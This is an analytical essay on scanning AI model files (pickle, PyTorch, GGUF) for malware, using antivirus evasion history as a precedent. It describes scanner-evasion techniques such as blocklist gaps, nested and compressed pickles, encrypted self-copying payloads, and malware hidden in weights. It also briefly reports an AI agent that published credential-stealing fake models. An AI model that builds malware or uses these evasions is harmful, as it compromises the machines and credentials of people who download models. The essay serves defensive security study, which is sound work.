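# Antivirus Evasion History as a Precedent for Scanning AI Model Files

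## What model files are and how they are scanned

A model file stores a trained AI model so that others can run it. Some formats hold only numbers, but others also hold instructions that the computer carries out while opening the file, and an attacker who writes those instructions can take over the machine of anyone who opens it. The websites where people share models therefore scan uploads for malware, software written to harm or take over the machine that runs it. Antivirus programs have scanned ordinary programs since the 1980s, and malware authors have spent that time finding ways past them. That history is the nearest precedent for what may happen to model scanners, though how closely it applies depends on what model files are and who handles them.

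### From trained model to file

A neural network consists of an architecture, which describes the calculations to perform, and weights, which are the numbers set by training. A large language model has billions of weights, arranged in tables called tensors. While the model runs, the architecture and weights are held in memory as objects of a programming language, usually Python. Saving the model turns these objects into a sequence of bytes. To load it, a program or library function called the loader reads the bytes and turns them back into objects.

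A format for this can be very plain. GGUF, which people use to run language models on their own computers, is close to the simplest case. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes the layout: a header and some metadata, then a table of the tensors, then padding, then the weights. The loader looks up where each tensor starts and copies the numbers into memory. Copying needs no instructions from the file. (The metadata does include a chat template, a small program for formatting conversations, and attackers have found uses for it.)

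Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, is far more flexible. It can save nearly any Python object, including those of types the programmer has defined, so machine-learning libraries adopted it. PyTorch, one of the most popular, writes a ZIP archive containing a pickle named `data.pkl`. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) explains that PyTorch users can save either the whole model or just the weights. PyTorch recommends saving just the weights, but then the recipient has to get the code for the architecture separately, and many people prefer to send one file that works. Even a weights-only save contains a pickle, though a simple one.

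### Pickle files are programs

A pickle is a short program for rebuilding an object. The loader runs it on a stack machine, a simple computer whose working memory is a stack of items. Each instruction, or opcode, puts something on top of the stack or takes something off it. Most of the language's 68 opcodes do routine tasks, such as putting a number on the stack or adding an item to a list.

*Pickle Scanning*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest site for sharing models, includes a harmless example. A few lines of Python define a class (a type of object) named `Data` with one field, `important_stuff`, then create an object with the text "42" in that field and save it. The file is 62 bytes long and contains 20 instructions. Seven are MEMOIZE, which keeps a copy of the top item in case a later instruction needs it. No later instruction uses these copies, so the table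 leaves out all seven.

| First byte | Opcode | What the loader does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | PROTO | Reads the version of the format, 4 | empty |
| 95 | FRAME | Reads the length of the rest, 51 bytes | empty |
| 8c | SHORT_BINUNICODE | Adds the text `__main__` | `__main__` |
| 8c | SHORT_BINUNICODE | Adds the text `Data` | `__main__`, `Data` |
| 93 | STACK_GLOBAL | Takes off both texts and fetches the class of that name | the class `Data` |
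| 29 | EMPTY_TUPLE | Adds an empty set of arguments | the class, no arguments |
| 81 | NEWOBJ | Takes off both and calls the class to create an object | a blank `Data` object |
| 7d | EMPTY_DICT | Adds an empty dictionary | the object, a dictionary |
| 8c | SHORT_BINUNICODE | Adds the text `important_stuff` | the object, the dictionary, one text |
| 8c | SHORT_BINUNICODE | Adds the text `42` | the object, the dictionary, two texts |
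| 73 | SETITEM | Files "42" under `important_stuff` in the dictionary | the object, the filled dictionary |
| 62 | BUILD | Copies the dictionary's contents into the object | the finished object |
| 2e | STOP | Returns the object to the program that asked for it | empty |

Two rows matter for security. At STACK_GLOBAL, the loader imports the Python function or class named in the file. At NEWOBJ, it calls what it imported. Here the name is `Data`, and the call only creates a blank object. A malicious pickle has the same structure but a different name, such as that of a built-in Python function that executes text as code. The call then passes the attacker's text to that function. The import alone can be enough to cause harm, because Python runs a module's top-level code the first time a program imports it.

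Ohayon and colleagues count six opcodes that can lead to running code. GLOBAL imports an object, INST imports one and calls it in one step, and OBJ, NEWOBJ, NEWOBJ_EX and REDUCE call something already on the stack. The count may be incomplete, because it leaves out STACK_GLOBAL, the opcode in the example, which Hugging Face includes with GLOBAL and REDUCE on a shorter list of dangerous instructions. The name of the import follows GLOBAL directly in the file, but STACK_GLOBAL takes the name from the stack, so a scanner has to work out what the stack holds at that moment.

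A pickle can contain only the name of a function or class, not its definition, and this limitation helps defenders a great deal. The 62 bytes do not define the class `Data`, so loading them fails on a machine that lacks it. An attacker therefore has to start from functions that the victim's computer already has or can get, and has to name them. Anyone can read those names without running the file by using the disassembler in Python's *pickletools* module.

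### From uploader to user

Most model files reach their users through a hub, a website where anyone can publish a model. Each model sits in a repository, which is a folder with a version history. Hugging Face is by far the largest hub. Düzgün counted 3,273,389 public model repositories there on 26 November 2026. Huang (2026) reported in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that it had more than 18 million users in September, when NVIDIA agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion.

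Hugging Face scans every file uploaded to a repository each time the repository changes. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page, a scan can take a few minutes, and a file has no badge if its scan is unfinished or has failed. A single unsafe file puts a warning on the repository. Users still decide whether to use the model, but they may never see the warning because they seldom download models by hand. Two or three lines of Python can download and load a model, and some software packages download models without notifying the user.

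Repositories can also hold ordinary Python files, which some models need to run, so a scanner that checks only model files may cover just part of what a user downloads. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security company JFrog caught an AI agent publishing fake models that stole passwords and keys. The first had its malicious code in Python files and again in two pickles. The second had only code and no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it.

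Hugging Face now shows verdicts from five scanners: ClamAV, PickleScan, Protect AI's Guardian, JFrog's scanner and VirusTotal (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, *ShadowPickle*, 2026).

ClamAV is a free antivirus engine maintained by Cisco. In August 2025 Cisco announced that ClamAV could detect risky pickle and PyTorch files and that the company would use it to scan every public file on the Hugging Face hub. Hugging Face's pickle guide is out of date on this point and still warns that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits. PickleScan reads the imports in a pickle and compares them with lists of safe and dangerous ones, which Hugging Face maintains on a best-effort basis. Matthieu Maitre started PickleScan, and Hugging Face, which had its own similar tool, worked with Microsoft to develop it. It is the only scanner on the hub that shows users the imports themselves.

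The other three come from outside companies. Guardian was introduced in October 2024 and had scanned 4.47 million model versions by the following April, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*. It covers pickle, Keras (another machine-learning library) and other formats. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Guardian, it also uses reports from outsiders whom Protect AI rewards for finding new exploits. JFrog built its scanner to reduce false alarms. Code in a model file is often harmless, so the scanner analyses what the code does before classifying the file. VirusTotal, a service that checks a file with dozens of antivirus engines, joined in October 2025.

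The five verdicts are not fully independent. ClamAV is also one of the engines inside VirusTotal, and VirusTotal (2025) was adding PickleScan and ModelScan, Protect AI's open-source scanner, to its tools. A trick that evades one of these programs may therefore produce several clean verdicts.

Smaller hubs do less scanning. Pradhan and colleagues uploaded malicious test models to ModelScope, GitHub and OpenCSG. ModelScope and GitHub have no scanner for model files. OpenCSG has one, but it never scanned the uploads.

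### Four kinds of defence

An antivirus engine checks files of every type, mainly against signatures, which are patterns that identify known malware. ClamAV is one such engine, and VirusTotal is a collection of them.

Import-based static scanners, such as PickleScan and ModelScan, check a pickle without running it. They extract the names of its imports and compare them against a blocklist, an allowlist, or both.

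Some tools do run the file. ModelTracer, a research program, loads a model and records its calls to the operating system, such as a call to start another program. This is slower than inspecting the file without running it, and is safe only in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the file can do no damage.

A restricted loader runs on the user's machine when a model file is loaded and blocks any import outside its allowlist. The best-known example is weights-only mode, now the default in PyTorch.

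### Antivirus software in dates

Antivirus software finds, blocks and removes malware. In 1971 a program named Creeper copied itself between mainframe computers, and a later program, Reaper, deleted it. A virus, strictly speaking, is malware that copies itself into other files. Brain, the first virus to spread among IBM-compatible PCs, appeared in 1986. The first commercial scanners, including McAfee's VirusScan, came out in 1987. That year Fred Cohen, who had coined the term "computer virus", wrote that no algorithm can perfectly detect every possible virus. By the end of 1987 other programs were looking for suspicious features instead of known viruses, and in 1991 F-PROT released the first engine of this type that resembles modern ones. ClamAV followed in 2001. The testing institute AV-TEST had 28,613 distinct malware samples in its collection in 1994 and 333,425 in 2005, and it counted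 almost 5.5 million new ones in 2007 alone. Vendors began to move part of the detection to their own servers in 2008. From about 2013 they relied increasingly on machine learning and on behavioural detection, which classifies a program by what it does when it runs.

### When the antivirus precedent holds

Antivirus history is a precedent for scanning model files only where the same causes are at work. If an evasion succeeded because of how executable programs work or how people used them, we can expect it to succeed again only if the same condition holds for model files. Likewise, a defence that failed against viruses may work well on model files if the reason it failed is absent.

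Some of the causes clearly differ. An ordinary program may have legitimate reasons to delete files, open network connections or start other programs, so an antivirus engine can hardly condemn it for any of these. Loading a model file only has to rebuild a model, so a pickle that opens a network connection on loading is very suspicious. Safe and suspicious behavior are still hard to separate completely, because machine-learning libraries use different functions to rebuild their objects and keep changing them. For that reason, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, consider a single stable list of safe functions impractical.

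Model formats are also few, and people can change them. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists only nine file types that the company's Xray product checks for malicious code. Model weights don't need to contain executable code, and the safetensors format already stores them without any. The virus problem could not have been solved this way, because people need executable programs.

A model hub can take down malicious files, whereas no one could recall the viruses of the 1980s, which travelled from hand to hand on floppy disks. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories of the password-stealing campaign on the day they appeared. It also disabled five repositories with malicious GGUF files that Düzgün had found. But a takedown doesn't remove copies on other sites or on people's disks. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that an exact copy of one of those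 five files was still available on 29 November 2026 on Ollama, another distributor of models, with 173 downloads.

Attackers can test model files against scanners at least as easily as virus writers could test viruses against antivirus products. A virus writer could buy the popular products and adjust a virus until none of them detected it. PickleScan and ModelScan are free, and Pradhan and colleagues describe them as the open-source variants of two scanners that Hugging Face runs. An attacker can privately test a file against both as often as necessary. The commercial scanners are only slightly harder to test against, because Hugging Face displays their results. Pradhan and colleagues uploaded a sample of each of their attacks and read the results on the site.

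## Byte signatures and blocklists of imports

The first antivirus programs searched files for known strings of bytes. Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, explains why this worked. Early viruses that attached themselves to programs made exact copies, so every infected program contained the same machine-language instructions. An analyst studied each new virus and chose as its signature a sequence of instructions that appeared in every copy of the virus and in no other program. The scanner read every program on the computer from beginning to end and reported an infection wherever it found a signature from its list.

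If a sequence is missing from some copies of the virus, the scanner won't detect those copies. If it appears in harmless programs, the scanner raises false alarms that someone has to spend time investigating. Longer signatures cause fewer false alarms because they are less likely to appear in a harmless program by chance. They also make it harder to mistake one virus for another.

### Faster searches

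Scanning whole programs became slow as the list of signatures grew. Early PCs ran at 4.77 megahertz, and a scanner had to look for hundreds of signatures in hundreds of kilobytes of programs. Antivirus developers saved time by searching only the places where viruses usually were.

Most viruses attached themselves to the beginning or end of a program, and nearly all were smaller than 4 kilobytes. A scanner could therefore check only a few kilobytes at each end, less than 8 in total.

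Another method, entry-point scanning, follows the path that the computer takes when it starts a program. The entry point is the location of the first instruction that runs. Nachenberg gives the procedure in four steps:

1. Set E to the program's entry point.
2. Look at the instruction at E.
3. If this instruction jumps to another location, set E to that location and return to step 2.
4. Search the bytes at E for signatures.

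Suppose a virus has added itself to the end of a program, at byte 50,000, and replaced the program's first instruction with a jump to that byte. The scanner reads the jump, moves to byte 50,000 and finds the virus without reading the bytes in between.

Each shortcut relied on a habit of virus writers. Checking the ends of a file works only if viruses are small and sit there. Entry-point scanning works only if the virus takes control as soon as the program starts, through jumps that the scanner can follow. Virus writers had good reason to do this, since code at the entry point always runs when the program starts. But an entry-point scanner would miss a virus that took control later, from somewhere in the middle of the program.

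Pickle scanners use a similar shortcut. Nearly all of a large model file is weights, which the computer only copies, so the scanner skips them and reads the pickles. Ohayon and colleagues measured an average of 0.17 seconds per file for PickleScan and 11.9 seconds for ClamAV. This shortcut is better justified than the old ones, because only the pickles in a PyTorch file contain instructions. It still depends on the scanner finding every pickle the loader will open, and attackers have exploited that dependence too.

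### The wait for a signature

By November 1996 there were more than 10,000 viruses for DOS, the operating system of most PCs. An analyst can't write a signature for a virus without a sample of it. Someone had to catch the virus, notice it and send it in, then the analyst had to study it and the vendor had to get the new signature to its customers. This delay was tolerable because a new virus usually took several months to spread around the world, about as long as users took to receive updates.

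IBM expected the internet to upset this balance, and in 1997 it was preparing to pilot a system that would do the analyst's work automatically. When IBM's antivirus software came across a program that looked infected but matched no known signature, it would send a copy to a laboratory. For a virus that infected program files, the laboratory's computers would then:

1. run the sample among several dozen decoy programs, so that the virus infected them;
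2. compare the infected decoys with their clean originals, and keep the stretches of bytes that the virus had added every time;
3. discard any stretches that held data, because data vary more between copies than instructions do;
4. take each sequence of a fixed length, typically between 16 and 24 bytes, and estimate how likely it was to occur in a harmless program;
5. choose the least likely sequence, and test it on the infected decoys and on a collection of clean programs.

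Steps 2 and 4 automate the analyst's two conditions. For step 4, IBM counted how often the five-byte sequences within each candidate occurred in a collection of about 20,000 ordinary programs, then combined the counts into a probability for the whole candidate. The probabilities were inaccurate because patterns in program code extend over more than five bytes, but they ranked the candidates well, which was all the system needed to choose one.

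For most viruses the whole process took less than two minutes. IBM expected to protect very many customers within hours of a virus's discovery, which would have removed most of the delay. But the system couldn't start until the virus had reached someone's computer and looked suspicious.

A model hub avoids part of this delay because it runs the scanner itself. A new signature can protect everyone who downloads from the hub without any of them installing an update, although files already on the hub have to be scanned again. But signatures are less useful against malicious model files than against viruses. A virus spreads by copying itself, so a sample from one computer is a good guide to the infection on the next. An attacker writes and uploads each malicious model file, and can easily put different code in the next one. Because these files don't copy themselves, IBM's decoys would not have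 caught any of them.

### Antivirus engines on model files

Protect AI's *Model Files are Invisible Viruses* describes a small test of ordinary antivirus products, for which Protect AI made four versions of a model from XGBoost, a machine-learning library. The first version was clean. The second contained a reverse shell, which connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on it. The third contained the same reverse shell in base64, a common encoding that rewrites data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The fourth contained Meterpreter, a reverse shell from a well-known hacking toolkit that attackers have used for 20 years.

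No product flagged the clean model. AVG and Avast, which are almost identical, detected the plain reverse shell, but Microsoft Defender and BitDefender did not. No product detected the base64 version. The encoding had changed the bytes, so a signature for the plain version no longer matched. Malwarebytes missed all three malicious files, including the one with Meterpreter, which Gmail delivered as an attachment. Protect AI sells a competing scanner, and one example of each attack is too few to estimate a detection rate.

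Ohayon and colleagues ran ClamAV on far more files. Their first collection held 79 malicious and 648 harmless files from Hugging Face. ClamAV detected three of the malicious files, or 3.8%, and raised one false alarm. It detected 26.8% of the malicious files in their second collection, which Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) had assembled for *PICKLEBALL*, a study of restricted loading. (Ohayon and colleagues counted 82 malicious files in this collection, but the percentages for ClamAV and PickleScan fit a total of 71, so some files probably dropped out.) ClamAV's signatures thus met the analyst's second condition almost perfectly but failed the first, because they described malware that was mostly not in these files.

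VirusTotal did hardly better, with 7.7% on each collection, but this number measures something different. Ohayon and colleagues looked up each file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, to see whether an antivirus engine had ever flagged a file with that hash. They never sent VirusTotal the files themselves, so a malicious file that nobody had submitted before could not produce a match. A hash is in effect a signature that covers the whole file, so altering a single byte defeats it.

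Pradhan and colleagues give a fairer picture of VirusTotal because they report its verdicts on files that Hugging Face had passed to it. They looked at samples of six attack techniques, including three of their own. One of VirusTotal's 77 engines flagged one sample, and no engine flagged the other five. ClamAV missed all six. These results appeared in July 2026, almost a year after Cisco announced that ClamAV could detect risky pickle files. Some samples were only demonstrations. One just creates an empty file, so an antivirus engine might reasonably let it pass.

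### Lists of dangerous imports

An import scanner only needs to recognise the names that a pickle imports, not the attacker's code. ModelScan relies mainly on a blocklist. Hugging Face gives a file an intermediate warning if it contains an import that is on neither PickleScan's safe list nor its dangerous list. Fickling translates a pickle into readable Python code and, by default, accepts only a short list of imports. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes how its makers adapted it for machine learning.

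On the first collection, Ohayon and colleagues found that PickleScan detected 77 of the 79 malicious files and ModelScan detected all of them. Both tools also flagged every harmless file, a true-negative rate of 0%. A scanner that flags every file catches all the malware, so the high detection rates alone are weak evidence that either tool can distinguish malicious files from harmless ones.

Fickling apparently did better with harmless files, passing 85.71% of them, and detected 57.14% of the malicious ones. These figures can't describe the whole collection, because no whole number of files out of 79 comes to 57.14%. They are consistent with Fickling's overall score only if they cover at most 154 of the 727 files.

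The 0% rates depend on where the harmless files came from. Ohayon and colleagues labelled the files by converting each pickle to Python code and inspecting it, but they don't explain how they chose the files. A typical sample of harmless files is unlikely to have produced such a result. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected Hugging Face's verdicts on 8,859 pickle files from popular recent repositories. The hub marked 5,840 as safe, 2,998 with "caution" and only 21 as unsafe. Even if every caution counts as an alarm, about two thirds of the files passed.

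One possible explanation is that Ohayon and colleagues picked many files that Hugging Face had already flagged. They write that about 98% of the files flagged as unsafe on the hub are harmless, so they were certainly interested in such files. If they did choose this way, PickleScan's 0% is a result of that choice and doesn't measure how often the scanner errs on ordinary models. Another possible explanation is that they misread the scanner's output.

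Qin and colleagues tested the effect of selection. They inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious, but the three scanners they ran each flagged all 21. They then ran the same scanners on 685 harmless files for which Hugging Face had no verdict. PickleScan flagged 22.8% of those it could read, and ModelScan flagged none.

Bias in the choice of test models can also make a scanner look more accurate than it is. Pradhan and colleagues report no false alarms from PickleScan or ModelScan on 3,000 harmless models, but they had first checked that Hugging Face's scanners, which include PickleScan, had not flagged these models.

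The table gives the share of harmless files that each tool flagged. Qin and colleagues count only files that the tool managed to read.

| Harmless files | PickleScan | ModelScan | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 popular models that Hugging Face had not flagged (Pradhan and colleagues) | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| 685 files with no Hugging Face verdict (Qin and colleagues) | 23% | 0% | 99% |
| 252 files in the PickleBall collection (Kellas and colleagues) | not tested | 6% | not tested |
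| The same collection, counted as 255 files (Ohayon and colleagues) | 7% | 100% | 43% |
| 648 files, chosen by an unknown rule (Ohayon and colleagues) | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| 21 files that Hugging Face had marked unsafe (Qin and colleagues) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kellas and colleagues found that ModelScan passed 236 of the 252 harmless files in the PickleBall collection, while Ohayon and colleagues, using practically the same files, found that it passed none. The selection of files can't explain this difference. The versions of ModelScan may have differed, but a mistake in running the tool or reading its output seems more likely. That casts doubt on Ohayon and colleagues' other result for ModelScan, its perfect detection of malicious files.

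The other two teams provide better evidence on detection. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, ModelScan caught 75 of 84 malicious files. Five of the nine it missed used functions absent from its blocklist. Three fetched a further payload while loading, which the scanner could not inspect beforehand. The last contained an early STOP instruction, after which ModelScan stopped reading. Qin and colleagues assembled 92 malicious files, partly from the same collection. ModelScan missed seven of those it could read, while PickleScan missed none.

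These rates probably make the scanners look better than they are. Most of the malicious files use attacks that researchers had already published, so blocklist maintainers had had time to add the functions they used. When Pradhan and colleagues created 3,000 malicious files with new techniques, the open-source versions of PickleScan and ModelScan detected none of them.

### Scanners as an admission gate

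Companies often keep an internal store of approved models and have to decide which outside models to let in. *Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, 2026), a study for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, tested whether a static scanner could make this decision. Nice built a controlled collection of clean and poisoned files, using three common ways of saving a model and several groups of dangerous opcodes. Nice added the malicious instructions, so there was no doubt about which files were poisoned.

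Nice compared four tools: Python's *pickletools* disassembler, Fickling, ModelScan and PickleScan. Static scanning could detect the added instructions, but some tools flagged too many clean models, and others missed poisoned files in particular formats. Nice therefore judged it brittle to rely on a single tool to admit or reject models.

Adding more scanners helps only up to a point. A company that rejects a file whenever any scanner flags it gets the false alarms of the strictest one, and if that is Fickling with its default list, nearly every model would be rejected. If the company admits a file whenever any scanner passes it, an attack needs to evade only one of them. The remaining option is to have people examine the files on which the scanners disagree. At the 22.8% false-positive rate that Qin and colleagues measured for PickleScan, a company considering 1,000 harmless models would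 have about 228 to examine.

Each examination can take considerable effort. Kellas and colleagues describe a model that finds names in English text and had over a million downloads. Hugging Face marked its imports as suspicious. To establish that the model was harmless, they had to review the operations in the pickle and then read the source code of the library that produced the pickle. Few users have the time or knowledge to do this for every model.

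### One name, many payloads

Import blocklists share the main weakness of byte signature lists because they contain only what someone already knows to be dangerous. A function that nobody has thought to add will pass, and the list grows after an attack has come to light. One early technique hid a malicious pickle behind a harmless one and used a compression library to disguise the payload. It worked until scanner developers responded, according to Pradhan and colleagues, by making their tools read the later pickles and adding the library to their blocklists.

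Blocklists are much stronger than signatures in another respect. A byte signature identifies one piece of code, which the attacker can rewrite, but a blocklist entry covers every use of a particular function. If the list forbids the Python function that runs system commands, it covers any reverse shell, password stealer or disk-encrypting program that uses it, including those that nobody has written yet.

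In Protect AI's test, for example, all the antivirus products missed the base64-encoded reverse shell, but ModelScan detected every malicious file. The encoding changed the text that the pickle passed to the dangerous function, but it could not change the function's name, because the loader needs the name to find the function. Writers of ordinary viruses did not have this constraint, because machine code can carry its own harmful instructions without naming a Python function.

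A blocklist is weaker on the analyst's second condition, that no harmless file should match. IBM could test a signature on thousands of clean programs and choose another sequence if it matched one of them. Blocklist maintainers can't do this because they have only one name for each function. Most of the 21 harmless files in the test by Qin and colleagues were image-recognition models that use `getattr`, a built-in Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Attackers can use `getattr` to reach functions that they could not import openly. Blocking it would reject these models, but allowing it would leave attackers a useful tool. A scanner can't separate the two uses by the name alone, so it would also have to examine what the pickle does with the function.

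## Encrypted, packed and compressed payloads

A byte signature stops working when the bytes change, and encryption changes nearly all of them at once. Virus writers therefore began to encrypt their viruses. According to Nachenberg, an encrypted virus has two parts: a body, which holds the virus's instructions in encrypted form, and a short decryption routine. It spreads in five steps:

1. The user starts an infected program, and the decryption routine runs first.
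2. The routine decrypts the body in the computer's memory, using a key.
3. The routine hands control to the body, which looks for another program to infect.
4. The body encrypts a copy of itself, usually with a new key, and attaches the copy to that program.
5. The body also attaches the decryption routine, so that the new copy can run.

Nachenberg illustrates this with a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. With a key of 1, the word VIRUS becomes WJSVT, and with a key of 2 it becomes XKTWU, so a signature taken from the encrypted text of the first copy doesn't match the second. But both copies need readable instructions for shifting the letters back, and these are the same apart from the key.

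The decryption routine can't be encrypted, because the computer has to run it before anything else, so antivirus analysts began using it as the signature. Most routines contained at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes, and many analysts could name a virus from its routine alone. But these signatures were less reliable because they were short.

### X-raying

To confirm a match, some scanners tried to decrypt the suspected body, on the assumption that the virus used one of a few simple encryption methods. This was called X-raying. Skulason works through an example in *The Evolution of Polymorphic Viruses*.

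Suppose an analyst has decrypted one sample by hand and knows eight bytes that the body should contain. A suspicious file has eight different bytes in that place. Many viruses encrypted each byte with XOR, which compares two bytes bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. XORing an original byte with its encrypted version reveals the key. The table shows Skulason's bytes in hexadecimal (base 16, with digits 0 to F).

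| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known byte | B8 | 63 | 25 | B9 | 88 | 01 | CD | 21 |
| Encrypted byte | 18 | C4 | 8B | 0C | 34 | C2 | 07 | F0 |
| XOR of the two (the key) | A0 | A7 | AE | B5 | BC | C3 | CA | D1 |
| Increase in the key | | 07 | 07 | 07 | 07 | 07 | 07 | 07 |

The key starts at A0 and goes up by 7 with each byte, so the scanner can now decrypt the rest of the body without having looked at the decryption routine. The pattern is extremely unlikely to be a coincidence, because the first two keys determine it and random bytes would fit it in the other six places about once in 280 trillion tries.

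X-raying worked only if the virus used one or two simple operations, such as XORing each byte with a number or adding a number to it. A virus writer could defeat it by choosing an operation that the scanner didn't try, applying three or more operations to each byte, or encrypting the body several times. Repeating the same simple operation wasn't enough, since XORing with two fixed keys has the same effect as XORing with one. But if a virus mixed XOR with addition, the scanner could no longer find the keys directly by comparing bytes, and each further layer multiplied the combinations it had to try.

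Skulason thought that only two products had ever used X-raying and that both had mostly given it up. The more general solution was an emulator, a simulated processor on which the virus decrypts itself.

### Packers

A packer compresses or encrypts a finished program and adds a stub, a short routine that restores the program when it runs. Packers were originally a way to save disk space. They also let malware authors get the benefits of encryption without writing the encryption code themselves.

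In the simplest case, the stub writes the original program into memory and jumps to its first instruction. The file on disk contains only the stub and unreadable data, so signatures for the original program don't match. The stub can serve as a signature, but only for the packer, because every other program packed with the same tool has it too.

*Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2020) cites two estimates of how common packing is. In one study, 58% of malicious downloads had gone through an off-the-shelf packer. In another, 35% of packed malware used a custom packer. These figures can't be added together, because the second is a share of packed malware only. The 58% is uncertain because it depends on tools that recognise packers by signature and often report one where there is none.

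*PolyPack* (Oberheide, Bailey and Jahanian, 2009) reports a third, higher estimate that over 90% of 98,801 malware samples appeared to be packed. One popular identification tool found no known packer in 39,731 of the samples. Only a fifth of these shrank by more than 20% when compressed, which suggests that most of the others were already compressed or encrypted by a packer the tool couldn't identify.

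Oberheide and colleagues also measured how much packing helps an attacker. They ran 208 malware samples through 10 common packers, then scanned the originals and the packed versions with 10 antivirus engines. On average, an unpacked sample evaded 1.02 engines. Packing with UPX, one of the most popular packers, raised that average by only 0.44, but Themida raised it by 4.50, so a sample packed with Themida evaded more than half of the engines on average.

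Choosing the best packer for each sample added 4.83. Themida was the best choice for 122 samples, and a Nullsoft tool that many developers use to make ordinary installers was best for 59. Oberheide and colleagues' PolyPack service made this choice automatically. It could also repack a sample whenever an engine received a new signature, so a signature for one packed version might not be useful for long.

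Antivirus engines responded by unpacking programs before applying their signatures. Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues, in *SoK* (2015), tested how well the assumptions behind this held up. They studied more than 580 configurations of off-the-shelf packers, as well as malware that people had submitted to a public sandbox over seven years. Unpacking tools commonly assumed that:

- the whole original program is in memory at some moment;
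- several layers of packing come off one after another, with the original program in the last;
- the packer finishes before the original program starts;
- everything happens within one process, meaning one running program.

Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues found that common packers don't always meet these assumptions, and sorted packers into six types of increasing complexity. The simplest type, which includes UPX, has a single unpacking routine. The second type has several layers, and in the third the layers can loop back, so the original program need not be in the last one. In the fourth, some of the packer's code keeps running alongside the program. The two most complex types restore the program piece by piece, and some packers even repack each piece after it has run. An engine that copies the memory at one moment then gets only a fragment of the program. The constant unpacking also slows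 the program down.

### Packing and entropy

Antivirus engines could not block every packed program, because legitimate developers also use packers, for example to make it harder for others to study their code or remove its copy protection. Oberheide and colleagues noticed that one engine, AntiVir, seemed good at detecting malware packed with many tools. They warned that the engine might just be flagging any program with high entropy, which would cause many false alarms.

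Entropy measures how unpredictable a series of bytes is. If *p*ᵢ is the share of bytes that have the value *i*, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

A file's entropy is 0 if all its bytes are the same and 8 if all 256 possible values are equally common. English text has an entropy of about 4.7, and Mantovani and colleagues measured an average of 6.2 for ordinary machine code. Compression and encryption usually raise entropy much closer to 8, so many tools treat a program as packed if its entropy is 7 or more.

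Malware authors can keep the entropy below this threshold. XOR encryption with a one-byte key doesn't change the entropy, because it replaces each byte value with another and the frequencies stay the same. They can also pad the encrypted data with repeated bytes. Mantovani and colleagues collected 50,000 malicious programs with an entropy below 7 in every part of the file. When they ran these programs, over 30% unpacked hidden code.

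Entropy is even less informative for model weights. A weight is often a 32-bit number, and its last bits have so little effect on the model that they are close to random. The weights of harmless models therefore have high entropy, and an encrypted program hidden among them would not stand out.

Entropy might still help with the pickle inside a PyTorch file, which consists mostly of opcodes and short names, so a long stretch of random-looking bytes would be suspicious. This would not work for every library, because models from scikit-learn, another popular machine-learning library, often store their numbers inside the pickle itself.

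### Payloads hidden inside a pickle

A pickle can contain a second pickle, stored as a string of bytes, and call a function to load it. A scanner that reads only the outer pickle finds that function's name but not the inner pickle's imports.

Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) demonstrates Sticky Pickle, an attack closer to an encrypted virus. It stores compiled Python code in the pickle. This code contains the XOR-encrypted payload and a stub that decrypts and runs it. If the victim trains the model further and saves it again, the attack copies itself into the new file and can encrypt the payload with a new key. This self-copying makes Sticky Pickle a virus in the strict sense, unlike the malicious model files discussed so far.

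It also has an encrypted virus's weakness, a stub that stays the same apart from the key. The stub's compiled bytes could serve as a signature, at least until the attacker varied them. Matching them wouldn't require a scanner to interpret compiled code, which Trail of Bits argues static scanners can hardly do. The encryption is also the simplest kind, which X-raying handled well. Even IBM's decoy method might work if adapted. A laboratory could load the model in a sandbox, save it several times and look for what the copies have in common.

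The pickle must also name the function that turns the stored bytes back into code. A blocklist can include that function, whatever key is used, but harmless pickles often use it too, according to Trail of Bits. Packers pose the same problem, since the unpacking step is easy to see but doesn't prove that the contents are malicious.

### Compressed containers

Attackers can also compress the whole pickle. Ohayon and colleagues tested scanners on malicious pickles in ten forms: a plain pickle, a ZIP archive, a ZIP inside another ZIP, a tar archive and six compression formats, including gzip and xz. PickleScan, ClamAV, Fickling, ModelScan and VirusTotal detected almost only the plain pickles. VirusTotal's failures mean little, because the test again looked up only the files' hashes. Ohayon and colleagues' own machine-learning detector recognised the pickles in nearly every form.

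This resembles the success of packers against antivirus engines, but the cause is different. A packed program contains its own unpacking stub, and malware authors can write as many different stubs as they like. A compressed pickle has no stub and relies on the loader to decompress it. Joblib, a library that many people use to save scikit-learn models, does this for several common compression formats. The attacker therefore doesn't need a suspicious import to decompress the file, but can use only formats that the loader supports.

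A scanner can support the same formats and decompress them without a secret key. Developers can therefore fix the failures in this test, whereas the contest with custom packers has no natural end. Archives that the scanner and the loader interpret differently are a harder problem.

### Malware in the weights

Attackers can also hide a payload in the weights themselves. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) filled three of the four bytes in each weight with malware and used the other to keep the number within its normal range.

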